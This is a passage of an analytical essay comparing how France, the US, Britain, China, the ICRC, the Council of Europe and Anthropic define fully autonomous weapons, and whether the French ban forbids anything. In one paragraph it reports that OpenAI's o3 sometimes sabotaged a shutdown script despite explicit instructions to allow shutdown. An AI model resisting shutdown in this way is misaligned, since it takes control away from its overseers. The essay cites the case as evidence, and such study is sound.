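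Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they fire only at materiel (equipment, not people) and either defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, or protect uncrewed vehicles. Phalanx on a warship fits the second exemption almost perfectly. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

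The US directive has a rough counterpart to the French ban, though it does not define a forbidden category of weapon. It requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. A weapon that could give itself a new mission elsewhere would fail this requirement, and France would ban it too. The waiver does not seem to exempt such a weapon, because it lets the deputy secretary set aside the review, but the requirement also appears in the directive's general policy. On paper, the two governments reject much the same weapon. They differ over a weapon like Harpy, which France would permit under conditions that its commanders apply and the United States would send to the most senior Pentagon officials for review.

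The strictness of the American review depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define. Tan points out that in 2016 American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. Officials have a fairly definite text for deciding whether a weapon is autonomous, but reviewers must decide for themselves whether its operators have enough judgment over it.

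The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wanted the update to change the central definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American test concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, and that software which assigns targets to hundreds of drones can perform this function as well as any drone can. The researchers would therefore count such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without a further human step.

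The same CSIS analysis shows how loosely even specialists use the word "fully". It states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest, with its "fully autonomous" V2U. A few pages later, it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less than end-to-end autonomy.

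### The United Kingdom: from understanding orders to human involvement

The British Ministry of Defence set a much higher threshold in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2. An autonomous system had to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction" and of using that understanding, along with what it perceived around it, to choose a course of action. It had to be able to do this without depending on human oversight, although people might still oversee it. The doctrine classed a system that followed fixed rules in response to its sensors as automated, however well it performed. Under this definition, the ministry could say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

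In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained, fairly, that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments. Under the American definition, a weapon was autonomous if no person picked its target, while the British definition required it to understand the purpose of its mission, which no armed force's machines could do.

The British and French definitions both set a high threshold, but for different properties. A drone that could take an order such as "keep the enemy from using this road until dawn", work out what to attack, and never go beyond the order would be autonomous under the 2017 British doctrine. France would class it as partially autonomous, because it cannot leave its framework. A cruder drone might have no grasp of anyone's intentions, but be allowed by its programmers to widen its own search area when it finds nothing. The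 British doctrine would probably have called this drone automated, while France would forbid it if the wider search was not based on a commander's assessment.

Machines that understand intent also look less remote than they did in 2017. Researchers at CSIS say armies now want systems that can be given a goal and work out how to achieve it, including the route, the identification of the target and the method of attack. This is close to the British wording, so a definition that once put autonomous weapons in the distant future could come to cover weapons that the ministry wants to buy.

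The ministry has since changed its approach. Its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts, which is close to France's mission framework. The policy now concerns the same weapons that most other states discuss, but the difficulty is deciding what counts as "appropriate". In 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, so it has a standard for judging how people use a weapon but no definition of a fully autonomous one.

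### China: a weapon that nobody can stop

China gave the Geneva talks a list of five characteristics in a position paper of April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapon system, in this account:

1. carries enough of a payload to kill;
2. operates without human intervention or control during the whole of its task;
3. cannot be terminated once it has started;
4. kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
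5. evolves, by learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, very few conceivable machines qualify, and a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the class by fitting an off switch. The fourth characteristic makes the weapon indiscriminate, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this class would add little to existing law. The fifth is the closest to the French definition, which also concerns a machine that goes beyond its instructions. But France's Committee did not require that the machine be unstoppable, so a drone that could rewrite its own mission but could still be switched off by its crew by radio would be in the French forbidden class and not in the Chinese one.

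In a 2022 working paper, China kept the five characteristics as its criteria for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones. These may be highly autonomous, but they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and their use complies with humanitarian law. The two categories resemble France's distinction between full and partial autonomy, but China's condition for permitted weapons is stricter, because France does not require that a commander be able to stop a weapon at every moment. Some weapons also fit neither Chinese category. A loitering munition that never learns and attacks only radars is not "unacceptable", but it is not "acceptable" either if its crew cannot call it back after launch.

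### The ICRC and the Council of Europe

The ICRC's definition is broad by design. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, values it because lawyers can use it to define the subject before settling which weapons are objectionable. Calling Phalanx autonomous in this sense doesn't imply that it is objectionable. The question of what to forbid comes afterwards and depends on factors such as the type of target and whether users can foresee the effects.

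Cottier, a Swiss politician, wrote the report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that runs the European Court of Human Rights. He took over as rapporteur in June 2022 from Fabien Gouttefarde, one of the two deputies behind the French parliamentary report of 2020. Cottier's report recommends the French two-part approach almost unchanged: states should recognise that international law already prohibits fully autonomous lethal weapons, and should write rules for partially autonomous ones.

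Its definitions, however, come from different sources and are inconsistent. The summary defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "select targets and eliminate them without any meaningful human control". The draft resolution, which the Assembly's legal committee adopted unanimously in November 2022, starts from the ICRC's definition but excludes automatic systems whose programming makes their action "totally predictable", an exclusion the ICRC does not make. It later uses the wording of a proposal from a group of European states to describe the unlawful weapons as those operating "completely outside any human control and a responsible chain of command".

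A weapon can easily meet one of these descriptions and not another. A Harpy's crew answers to a chain of command and chooses where to send the weapon, so the weapon is not completely outside human control. People dispute whether the crew's control is *meaningful*. Cottier also worried that a European Commission expert group had defined these weapons in a way that included types long in use. Yet the ICRC definition, which Cottier calls a useful basis for legal analysis, also includes such types. So although the parliament was trying to endorse the distinction between full and partial autonomy, its text does not settle where that distinction lies.

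### The Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the phrase "fully autonomous" figured in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that the magazine calls unprecedented.

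In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He did not object to them in principle and thought they might prove important for national defence, but he held that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He supported partially autonomous weapons and gave those in use in Ukraine as the example.

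So Anthropic used the same two terms as France but drew the line between them in a different place. The loitering munition that hunts for armoured vehicles in one assigned valley is partially autonomous by France's definition but fully autonomous by Anthropic's, at least if nobody is watching. If the French ministry and the company signed a contract that excluded "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term, the company could honestly believe that the contract excluded this munition, and the ministry could honestly believe that it didn't.

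Shared definitions would have clarified Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon, but would not have resolved it. American rules permit autonomous weapons that have passed review, so a promise to allow any lawful use could cover the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

### Four weapons, seven definitions

The table applies each definition to the four systems introduced earlier. "Yes" means the weapon belongs to the class named in the first column. Phalanx is classified in its automatic mode with an operator watching, and "Harpy" refers to the original model. Britain's 2022 policy is left out because it can be applied only to a particular use of a weapon, not to the weapon itself.

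| Definition | Remotely piloted drone | Phalanx | Harpy | Target-recommendation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, "fully autonomous" (2021) | No | No | No | No |
| United States, "autonomous" (2023) | No | Yes, supervised | Yes | No, but may be part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| United Kingdom, "autonomous" (2017) | No | No, automated | No, automated | No |
| China, "unacceptable" (2022) | No | No | No, but perhaps not "acceptable" | No |
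| ICRC, "autonomous" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe report, "fully autonomous" (2023) | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, "fully autonomous" (2026) | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

All seven definitions agree on the drone, because its crew chooses every target and releases every weapon.

Governments disagree about whether Phalanx counts as autonomous. It picks out an incoming missile and fires without anyone's approval, so it meets the ICRC and American definitions. The American text also classes it as operator-supervised, which normally exempts it from the senior review. France excludes the gun because it cannot alter its rules or go beyond them. British doctrine excludes it because it only follows rules about speed and direction and does not understand what the captain wants. China's definition excludes it because the crew can switch it off and it does not learn. The Council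 of Europe report puts supervised weapons midway between autonomous and semi-autonomous ones but does not relate this category to its distinction between full and partial autonomy. Phalanx may meet only one of the two elements in Anthropic's wording. It automates selection and engagement, but a sailor who watches and can abort is not obviously out of the loop *entirely*.

No operator approves Harpy's strikes, and the answers differ more here. The United States, the ICRC and Anthropic count it as autonomous, since its crew chooses an area and a kind of radar and the weapon finds the particular one. An American crew that launched it at a single known radar, with no others nearby, might argue that they had selected the target and that the weapon was semi-autonomous on that occasion. France and Britain exclude it because it follows rules that people have fixed. Harpy falls outside China's "unacceptable"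 category because it neither learns nor attacks regardless of target, but it is "acceptable" only if someone can suspend it in flight. The Council of Europe report names loitering munitions that search a wide area as the likeliest autonomous weapons of the near future, which suggests that Harpy counts. But the report also requires that meaningful control be absent and excludes predictable automatic systems, and a Harpy's owner could use either point to argue that it doesn't count.

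No definition makes the recommendation software an autonomous weapon as long as an operator has to approve each target. The American entry differs slightly because the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon system may do. The software therefore falls under the directive if it is part of such a system, whereas France leaves decision-support software out of its classification. The change that CSIS proposes would matter here only if someone removed the operator's approval and connected the software directly to the weapons.

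### What follows for the first test

The first test concerns officials who share a text. Officials in Paris and Washington work from different texts, so disagreement between the rows of the table is not enough to fail that test.

The French definition does well by that standard on the four specimens. None of them can change its own rules, so clearly none is fully autonomous. The definition would be harder to apply to a drone whose software keeps learning during a mission. Officials would have to agree on whether new learning amounts to a new rule and whether it could take the weapon outside its framework, and they would probably need the developers' help. The American definition depends on whether an operator picked the target, which a trained observer can more often establish. It is doubtful mainly in borderline cases of a "specific target group". Britain's old test had no agreed way of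 showing that a machine understands intent. China's fifth characteristic depends on what people expected, and the engineers may have expected more than the soldiers did. The Council of Europe report does worst, because its readers must first choose which of its descriptions to apply.

France can reply to anyone who finds its usage eccentric that states may define their own terms, provided they say what they mean. Tax codes, for example, give "income" their own meaning, and nobody thinks them incoherent for it. France has published its definition and its reasons for it, which Britain has not done since 2022. France is not responsible for looser uses of "fully autonomous" by journalists or arms manufacturers.

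This reply is right about national law but less convincing for a public pledge, which people hear in the ordinary sense of its words. A French citizen who learns that the country has renounced fully autonomous weapons may well assume that it will never field something like Harpy, which its own maker advertises as fully autonomous. The reply is weaker still for diplomacy. Britain in 2017, China in 2018 and France in 2021 could each have signed a declaration against fully autonomous weapons in good faith without giving up Phalanx or Harpy, or even agreeing with the others on what they had renounced. Tan makes a similar point about treaties in general: governments that mean different things by the same words will struggle to write common rules, as they would have for chemical weapons if they had defined them differently.

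A treaty can avoid this problem by defining the weapons broadly and then stating which ones it prohibits and why. France and six other European states did this in their 2024 outline, and the Geneva experts also settled on a broad definition in 2026.

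## Does any weapon fall on the forbidden side?

A ban on fully autonomous weapons can help keep people in control only if someone might otherwise build them. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged in 2021 that France could seem to be renouncing something nobody had ever wanted. A report commissioned by the French government and published on the site AI for Humanity had warned in 2018 that too inclusive a definition would threaten weapons that armies already had, while too exclusive a definition would cover none of the relevant systems. The report suggested a scale of autonomy to avoid relying on one imperfect definition.

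### The objection in steps

The objection runs as follows:

1. A weapon is fully autonomous in the French sense only if it can change its own rules or its mission framework beyond the limits that commanders have set.
2. People write a machine's rules, including, as the Defence Ethics Committee stressed, any rule that lets it disregard the others. So a weapon could exceed its limits only if someone had deliberately given it the ability.
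3. Nobody would do that without a customer, and no commander wants a weapon that ignores orders.
4. So nobody will build such a weapon, and the ban forbids nothing.

French sources support the third step. Parly, the two deputies who reported in 2020, and Jeangène Vilmer all held that armies would have no use for a fully autonomous weapon.

A stronger version of the argument holds that such a weapon is logically impossible, whether or not any customer would buy one. The Committee noted that some experts regard self-modified programming as a contradiction in terms. If they are right, no weapon can belong to the forbidden class.

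They are wrong. An engineer who writes a procedure by which a program adjusts itself need not choose or foresee each adjustment, just as the people who write a constitution's amendment clause do not write every later amendment. Programs that learn from data routinely adjust themselves this way. The Committee's definition allows for this, since it describes a weapon that people have *programmed* to be capable of changing its rules. Whether the class is empty therefore depends on what engineers can build and what armies want.

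### Four ways to change a rule

"Changing its own rules" could mean at least four things. We can illustrate them with the earlier example of a munition that a commander sends to look for armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours.

The munition might go on learning during its flight. Suppose enemy crews have covered their vehicles with netting and branches, and the munition's software adjusts the features by which it recognises them. The wording of its framework would still be "armoured vehicles", but different objects would trigger an attack. If the adjustment went wrong and tractors began to match, the munition would attack things the commander never meant it to. The Committee saw this risk and also warned that new abilities could create a gap between what a weapon can do, what commanders intend and what soldiers know how to handle.

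The Committee considered continuous learning during a mission technically possible, but there is little public evidence that any armed force has fielded a weapon that retrains itself in flight. Developers can retrain the software on the ground and load a new version, which is closer to what the Committee recommends. A weapon that did learn in flight would be hard to place on the French scale. The joint doctrine centre says its "semi-autonomous" systems do not modify their "tactical libraries" without human intervention, and these libraries presumably include stored target signatures. The weapon would fall outside that category, yet the Committee would permit it if it stayed within its framework.

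The munition might instead change how it carries out its task, for example by flying around an air-defence battery or taking over the target of another munition that has been shot down. Weapons can already do this. Jeangène Vilmer counts the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb as partially autonomous, along with a Chinese loitering munition that flies in swarms. In a test in December 2020, an F-16 dropped two of the American bombs, which detected a jammer and checked it against priorities that a mission planner had loaded. The jammer was not the most important target, so the bombs' software identified the targets that were. A software fault then kept the new locations from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs fell on a fallback point. Ukrainian units have since used software from the company Swarmer that lets a small group of drones decide which one strikes first and adapt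 if one runs low on battery.

France is interested in the same techniques. The Committee's 2025 opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, available on the site Vie publique, lists programs that propose routes, responses to threats and a division of tasks among vehicles. It puts drones and swarms under the same heading. According to Pelliard, the French shipbuilder Naval Group is developing what it calls "controlled decision-making autonomy" for naval drones. If replanning counted as changing the rules, some weapons would certainly be forbidden, but France would have renounced weapons it wants.

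A more general order would leave more to the software. Suppose the commander orders the munition to keep the enemy from using the valley road until dawn. The munition would have to choose sub-goals, such as attacking tanks, fuel trucks or a bridge. Pelliard thinks a system that can work out its rules of engagement from a very general framework is probably feasible in the medium term. He adds that the rules people set could then become vaguer.

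Agents built on language models already work this way outside weapons. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps, carries them out through other software, and revises them when one fails. No fielded weapon is publicly known to choose its targets this way. But the CSIS researchers quoted earlier say armies want such systems, so the third step of the objection is wrong about this kind of weapon.

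Finally, the munition might reject the order, by leaving the valley for good or ignoring a recall. The objection that such a weapon would be militarily useless is fair here, but a weapon could acquire this tendency without anyone intending it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This was a laboratory test of a general-purpose model, and people disagree about why the model did it. But it counts against the second step, because no engineer had written a rule telling the model to resist. Engineers choose the training data and the rewards, but they don't foresee all the behaviour that results.

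### Which of the four does France forbid?

The answer varies between French texts. The Committee's definition covers only weapons that people have programmed to be able to exceed their framework, so it would miss a weapon that gained that ability in training. The seven-state outline annexed to France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024) drops the word "programmed" and covers any system able to set its own objectives or to change its programme or framework without human validation. France (2024) used a much narrower description in a paper for that year's meeting of CCW states, where fully autonomous systems are those acting "without any form of human subordination".

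| What the munition does | Does it exist? | Committee (2021) | Seven-state outline (2024) | French paper for the CCW meeting (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to recognise targets during the mission | Possible, but little public evidence in weapons | Permitted within the framework | Unclear: the update may modify the "initial programme" | Permitted |
| Replans its route or swaps tasks | Yes | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
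| Chooses sub-goals under a general order | In software agents; armies want it in weapons | Permitted if the order sets the limits | Unclear: the sub-goals may be its "own objectives" | Permitted |
| Rejects the order | Only as a fault | Forbidden if someone programmed the ability | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The outline seems to forbid the most weapons, but it lists these abilities to explain what it means to operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". A munition that updates its image recognition but still obeys a recall is not completely outside human control. A government could cite the list of abilities to argue that the outline forbids this munition, or cite the quoted phrase to argue that it doesn't.

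The simplest forbidden weapon needs no artificial intelligence. Adding one instruction to the munition's program, to search the next valley if the first is empty, would put it in the Committee's forbidden class. A competent engineer could write that instruction today, and a commander whose targets had driven off might want it. The forbidden class therefore contains at least one weapon that armies could build and might want, so the objection is false as stated.

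The commander can easily get around the ban, though, by naming both valleys in the order. The munition would then fly the same route and strike the same vehicle without leaving its framework. This may be an improvement, because the commander now has a reason to find out whether there is a village in the second valley. But a commander could also name every valley within range without looking at any of them, in which case the ban would change only the paperwork. A wide enough order can therefore take a weapon out of the forbidden class without restricting what it can do, which is a better objection to the ban than the claim that the class is empty.

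### What paragraph 55 concedes

Paragraph 55 of the Committee's opinion bears on whether anyone would want a forbidden weapon. As mentioned earlier, it acknowledges that commanders might in exceptional cases accept a weapon overriding its specifications, meaning the mission's limits of space and time. The original French text, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), is slightly more guarded, saying that this "pourrait apparaître" (might appear) to be an admissible option.

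The passage seems to be a warning, though it could also be read as permission to override the specifications when the advantage is large enough. Such permission would conflict with the Committee's guideline that a weapon should never be able to leave its framework unless the chain of command intervenes. The next sentence also suggests a warning, since it says that the dividing line must *therefore* rest on safeguards.

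This reading of the paragraph supports the ban but weakens one of the usual arguments for it, that the banned weapons have no military use. A weapon that might tempt a commander has some use, and a promise to give it up matters more than a promise to give up a useless one.

The paragraph is a bigger problem for the Committee's fifth principle, P5, which in French calls the distinction "une différence de nature", a difference in kind. France told the Geneva experts in 2021 that the two classes were "different objects". Yet the safeguards that separate them need not be part of the weapon. The "and" in the English version of P5 leaves some doubt about this, but the French original uses "ou" ("or") both there and in paragraph 55, so an organisational safeguard can be enough by itself.

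An army might have a munition programmed to search the next valley, but have standing orders that forbid crews to switch that function on. The munition is fully autonomous under the Committee's definition, because people have programmed it to be able to leave its framework. It could be partially autonomous under the French text of P5, because a standing order is an organisational safeguard. Two competent officials who read the same opinion and knew the same facts could therefore classify it differently, so the French distinction fails the first test of coherence for this munition.

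The Committee could answer that a difference in kind may depend on an arrangement. A treasurer who can pay out a company's money alone has a different power from one who needs a second signature, even if a memo moved the same person from one position to the other. This is a fair defence of "difference of nature" if the phrase means a difference between two ways of commanding a weapon, but it does not justify calling the weapons different objects. A foreign inspector who took the munition apart could not tell which class it belonged to without seeing the army's standing orders.

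### Banning weapons before they exist

Even if no army has a forbidden weapon, a ban may stop armies from acquiring one. The usual precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers. It prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but does not cover blindness that results incidentally from legitimate military uses of lasers, such as rangefinding. Like the French position, it forbids a narrow class of weapons and does not restrict a large and useful class of related technology.

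The precedent supports a ban on weapons that are close to production. By 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was already offering a blinding laser for sale and the US Army was developing a portable laser weapon, so the states that agreed to the protocol knew what they were giving up. A munition that widens its own search is comparable because engineers can build it, and so is one that chooses its own sub-goals, which they are getting closer to building. No company would try to sell a weapon that rejects all orders, so the precedent does not fit that case. It therefore helps France when France uses the Committee's definition, but hardly at all when France defines full autonomy as the absence of any subordination.

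Jeangène Vilmer (2022), in *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes*, gives a reason to keep a ban narrow. He sets chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions apart because they are problematic however they are used. That is not obviously true of every weapon that selects its own targets, since a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea endangers few civilians. A weapon that can go outside any limits its commander sets is more plausibly problematic in every use, because no choice of limits would make it safe.

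Campaigners have also made the preventive case, but for a much larger class of weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, which its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) defines as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Cottier's report to PACE (2023), the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, uses a similar test. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, started from the Pentagon's broad definition and argued that autonomous weapons were candidates for preventive arms control because only precursors existed. France cannot simply adopt these arguments, because they concern the danger of machines choosing whom to attack, and France permits machines to do that within a framework.

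A ban might also steer research and investment. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions sent a clear signal to manufacturers and financiers, made the weapons harder to export and stigmatised the countries that used them. It notes that the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine caused concern even though neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the treaty. The stigma evidently did not stop either country from using them, however. Those treaties also covered existing products, whose makers had something to lose. No manufacturer sells a weapon that fits the French description of full autonomy, so banning such weapons would give investors little to withdraw from.

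The European Union has a more direct instrument. *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a 2026 EGE student report, points out that the European Defence Fund regulation bars money for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. This could influence what engineers work on, but the criterion is again human control, and a weapon can fail it without changing its own rules.

The Committee opposed making fully autonomous weapons but wanted France to study how to defend against them. In its 2025 opinion, available on Vie publique, it went further and said that research programmes should be open, with no prohibitions laid down in advance, because France must know what devices an enemy could use. This is reasonable for a country that expects to face such weapons, but it leaves the renunciation little influence over what French laboratories study. The renunciation probably influences design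 more, because a manufacturer that wants to sell France a permitted weapon has to show that the weapon will stay within its framework, and may have to build in a lock that it would otherwise have left out.

France's best reply is that weapons in the forbidden class may be built later, even if none exist now. The Committee thought that armies could design, build and use fully autonomous weapons in the medium term. It expected that terrorist groups and some states might seek them regardless of the effects on civilians or even on their own troops. This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable weapons are useless, because that claim assumes users care about such effects. The Committee even urged France to prepare for "the likely event of their use". The official who carries out the ministry's AI strategy took a similar view at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee,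 telling deputies that the ministry should assume everything it can imagine as feasible will happen.

A French ban does not bind those groups and states, but an agreed definition would at least let other governments say what they object to. France has also proposed a committee of independent technical experts within the CCW. It would report periodically on new technology and help states adopt further measures. States would then not have to rely on a judgement made in 2021 about what machines could do.

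However, better technology alone will not put any weapon in the forbidden class, because commanders decide how wide a framework is. Suppose the experts reported that several armies had weapons that could choose their own sub-goals. Each government could reply that its weapons were only partially autonomous, because a commander had ordered them to do whatever was necessary to hold the road.

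## How much may a partially autonomous weapon decide?

A partially autonomous weapon may decide whatever its framework leaves open, which can be very little or a great deal. A gun that fires at missiles approaching a ship operates within a framework, and so does a munition that a commander sends to hunt armoured vehicles across a province for three days. France would permit both, and neither needs a person to approve the strike.

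### What a framework fixes

The Defence Ethics Committee's guidelines require commanders to set the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement for each mission. Commanders may also have the weapon identify and classify targets, so the target they set can be a type of object. The guidelines do not require a limit on the number of strikes, though a commander could add one as a constraint. The weapon then selects the particular object to attack, and when and where to attack it.

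This leaves little uncertainty about what the ship's gun will attack. The captain cannot know which missile will arrive or when, but knows that the gun will fire only at something fast, close and heading for the ship. The munition's commander knows much less. The munition will dive at an object that its software has matched to an armoured vehicle, but this could happen anywhere in several thousand square kilometres and at any time in three days, and the object may be in an empty field or next to a market.

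The permitted class also includes weapons that decide almost nothing. Pribetich told the National Assembly's European affairs committee that a guided missile is partially autonomous because it has a target and steers itself there. *The Drone War* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), by three French senators, gives the example of fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can redirect after launch. Pelliard says the French F21 torpedo uses AI to find the target its crew has assigned. A human still decides whether to fire, based on the surroundings, including whether third parties may be present.

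In their full report for the French Senate, the senators describe the operator of a partially autonomous weapon as "on the loop", able to interrupt the weapon but not necessarily involved in each decision. Their example, a fire-and-forget missile, does not fit this description because the crew cannot interrupt it. That matters little when someone chose the target moments before launch, but it would matter much more for the munition over the province, which is also called partially autonomous.

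The size of the framework also affects what investigators can ask after an accident. If a weapon like Phalanx destroyed a harmless aircraft, the Defence Ethics Committee would want to know who decided to use it in that environment and whether they knew such an error was possible. A captain who switches on the gun in a busy strait can reasonably answer for that choice, whereas a commander who approves a search of a whole province can foresee that mistakes are likely but can hardly foresee which ones.

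### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much size can matter. The figures are invented for illustration and describe no real weapon.

Suppose a weapon examines every vehicle in its area once, and has a fixed chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one. Call a strike on a civilian vehicle by mistake a wrongful engagement. The expected number is:

*civilian vehicles per square kilometre × area × chance of a false match*

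With the same software and type of target, a weapon that searches a larger area can be expected to make more wrongful engagements. Suppose there are 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the weapon mistakes 1% of them for targets. A search of 2 square kilometres covers 20 vehicles and gives an average of 0.2 wrongful engagements, or one every five missions. A search of 100 square kilometres covers 1,000 vehicles and gives an average of 10, if the weapon carries enough munitions.

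Time has a similar effect, because traffic brings new vehicles into the area. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour drive into the smaller area, and the weapon examines each once.

| Search | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km², a single sweep | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 km², a single sweep | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 km² for two hours, with traffic | 140 | 1.4 |
| 2 km² for three days, with traffic | 4,340 | 43.4 |

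In this example, watching a small area for three days produces more false matches than sweeping a large one once. A long mission also means the weapon scans the same vehicle repeatedly. If each scan carried an independent 1% risk of a false match, twenty scans would raise the risk to about 18%. But errors are rarely independent, since a truck with an unusual outline has the same outline in every scan. The real figure would probably be between 1% and 18%.

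The cap on munitions limits the damage some weapons can do. A loitering munition can hit only one wrong target. Its chance of finding at least one false match is about 18% in the sweep of 2 square kilometres and above 99.99% in the sweep of 100. For a launcher with fifty munitions, the cap gives no protection in either sweep.

One objection is that the calculation leaves out the real targets, which also use up munitions. Suppose the 100 square kilometres also contain ten armoured vehicles, and the munition recognises every one. It would then find, on average, ten true matches and ten false ones, so its single strike would have a 50% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, rather than being nearly certain to hit one. Now suppose the commander knows that five of the armoured vehicles are in one valley of 2 square kilometres, and limits the search to it. The munition would find, on average, five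 true matches and 0.2 false ones, and the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would fall to about 4%. A small framework therefore helps most when the commander knows where the targets are. This supports the French insistence that commanders assess the situation before they assign the task.

The false-match rate is also unlikely to stay constant as the area grows. Pelliard points out that a camera system trained to identify threats around the port of Toulon, with its hills, warships and pleasure boats, would not suit Abu Dhabi, which is close to the desert and has traditional Gulf vessels. A province contains more kinds of surroundings than a valley does, and some of them may be unlike anything in the training data, so the risk could grow faster than the area.

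Better software reduces false matches, but the false-match rate would have to fall from one in 100 to one in 5,000 for a search of 100 square kilometres to produce no more expected false matches than the small sweep. Commanders might also respond to better software by ordering wider searches, which would cancel the improvement. Pribetich warned that even a low error rate can have serious human consequences if a system works at great speed or on a large scale.

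The calculation shows that the size of the framework can matter more than the French label. A munition programmed to try the next valley when the first is empty is forbidden. If each valley covers 2 square kilometres, it searches at most 4 and would make at most 0.4 false matches on average. A permitted munition ordered to search 100 square kilometres would make 10 on average.

France could answer that its ban is meant to keep weapons within their orders as well as to prevent accidents. A commander ordered the search of 100 square kilometres and is responsible for it, but nobody ordered the search of the second valley. That distinction matters to a court or a parliament, but it doesn't change the danger to people driving in the area.

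The risk to civilians depends on how many civilian objects the weapon will examine and how often it will mistake them for targets, not on area alone. Over an empty sea, the product of these two numbers is zero, however far the gun can shoot.

### What machines decided in 2025 and 2026

Drones have shifted more choices from people to machines in Ukraine than anywhere else. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 drones a day and made 4.5 million in 2025. On parts of the front, jamming blocks almost all radio communication and satellite navigation, so the drones have to do more by themselves.

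The commonest answer is terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target, then software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. The French Senate describes software of this kind in some loitering munitions as an aid to the final approach that makes strikes more precise. The person chooses the target, and the machine chooses the path. But if the vehicle passes behind trees and the software picks up a similar one on the other side, the machine has in effect chosen a new target. Small error rates add up at this scale. If a tenth of the 15,000 daily drones used such software and one in a hundred of those followed the wrong object, there would be 15 such errors a day. (These rates, too, are invented.)

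Other weapons find the target themselves. Harop can do so in its mode that requires no human approval, and the CSIS researchers describe the Russian V2U as fully autonomous. The French Senate reports that Russia is increasing the autonomy of its Lancet munitions, but does not say whether a person still picks each target. Turkey is working on drones that could engage targets autonomously, but the senators say its current systems still rely on human supervision and use AI mainly to help people decide or carry out the mission.

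Defence against drones also favours more autonomy, because many small drones may attack at once. The most advanced systems can already help operators recognise targets, judge the threat and pick the most suitable weapon. France's Proteus, a 20-millimetre gun on a truck, uses AI to track several drones at once and help the operators direct their fire. From this description, a person still seems to decide when to shoot. Interceptor drones, a newer category, ram other drones or explode next to them. The senators want France to mass-produce these interceptors by 2035, but do not specify who would choose their targets.

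Le Gleut and colleagues argue that when autonomous systems fight one another, "the concept of lethality itself becomes meaningless". They have a point about intended targets, since nobody is on board an attacking drone, but their argument does not cover accidents. An interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft, and falling wreckage can kill people on the ground. The same framework could be harmless over an empty stretch of front and dangerous near an airport.

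### France's own programmes

The French loitering munition Damocles, made by Delair and KNDS, shows how a weapon's design can limit the framework it operates in. It came out of Colibri, a 2022 competition that the French Senate praises for its short list of requirements. The munition had to destroy a light armoured vehicle, stay in the air for thirty minutes, strike to within about a metre, and work within a radius of five kilometres. France has ordered 460 munitions and 115 ground stations, and deliveries began in late 2025.

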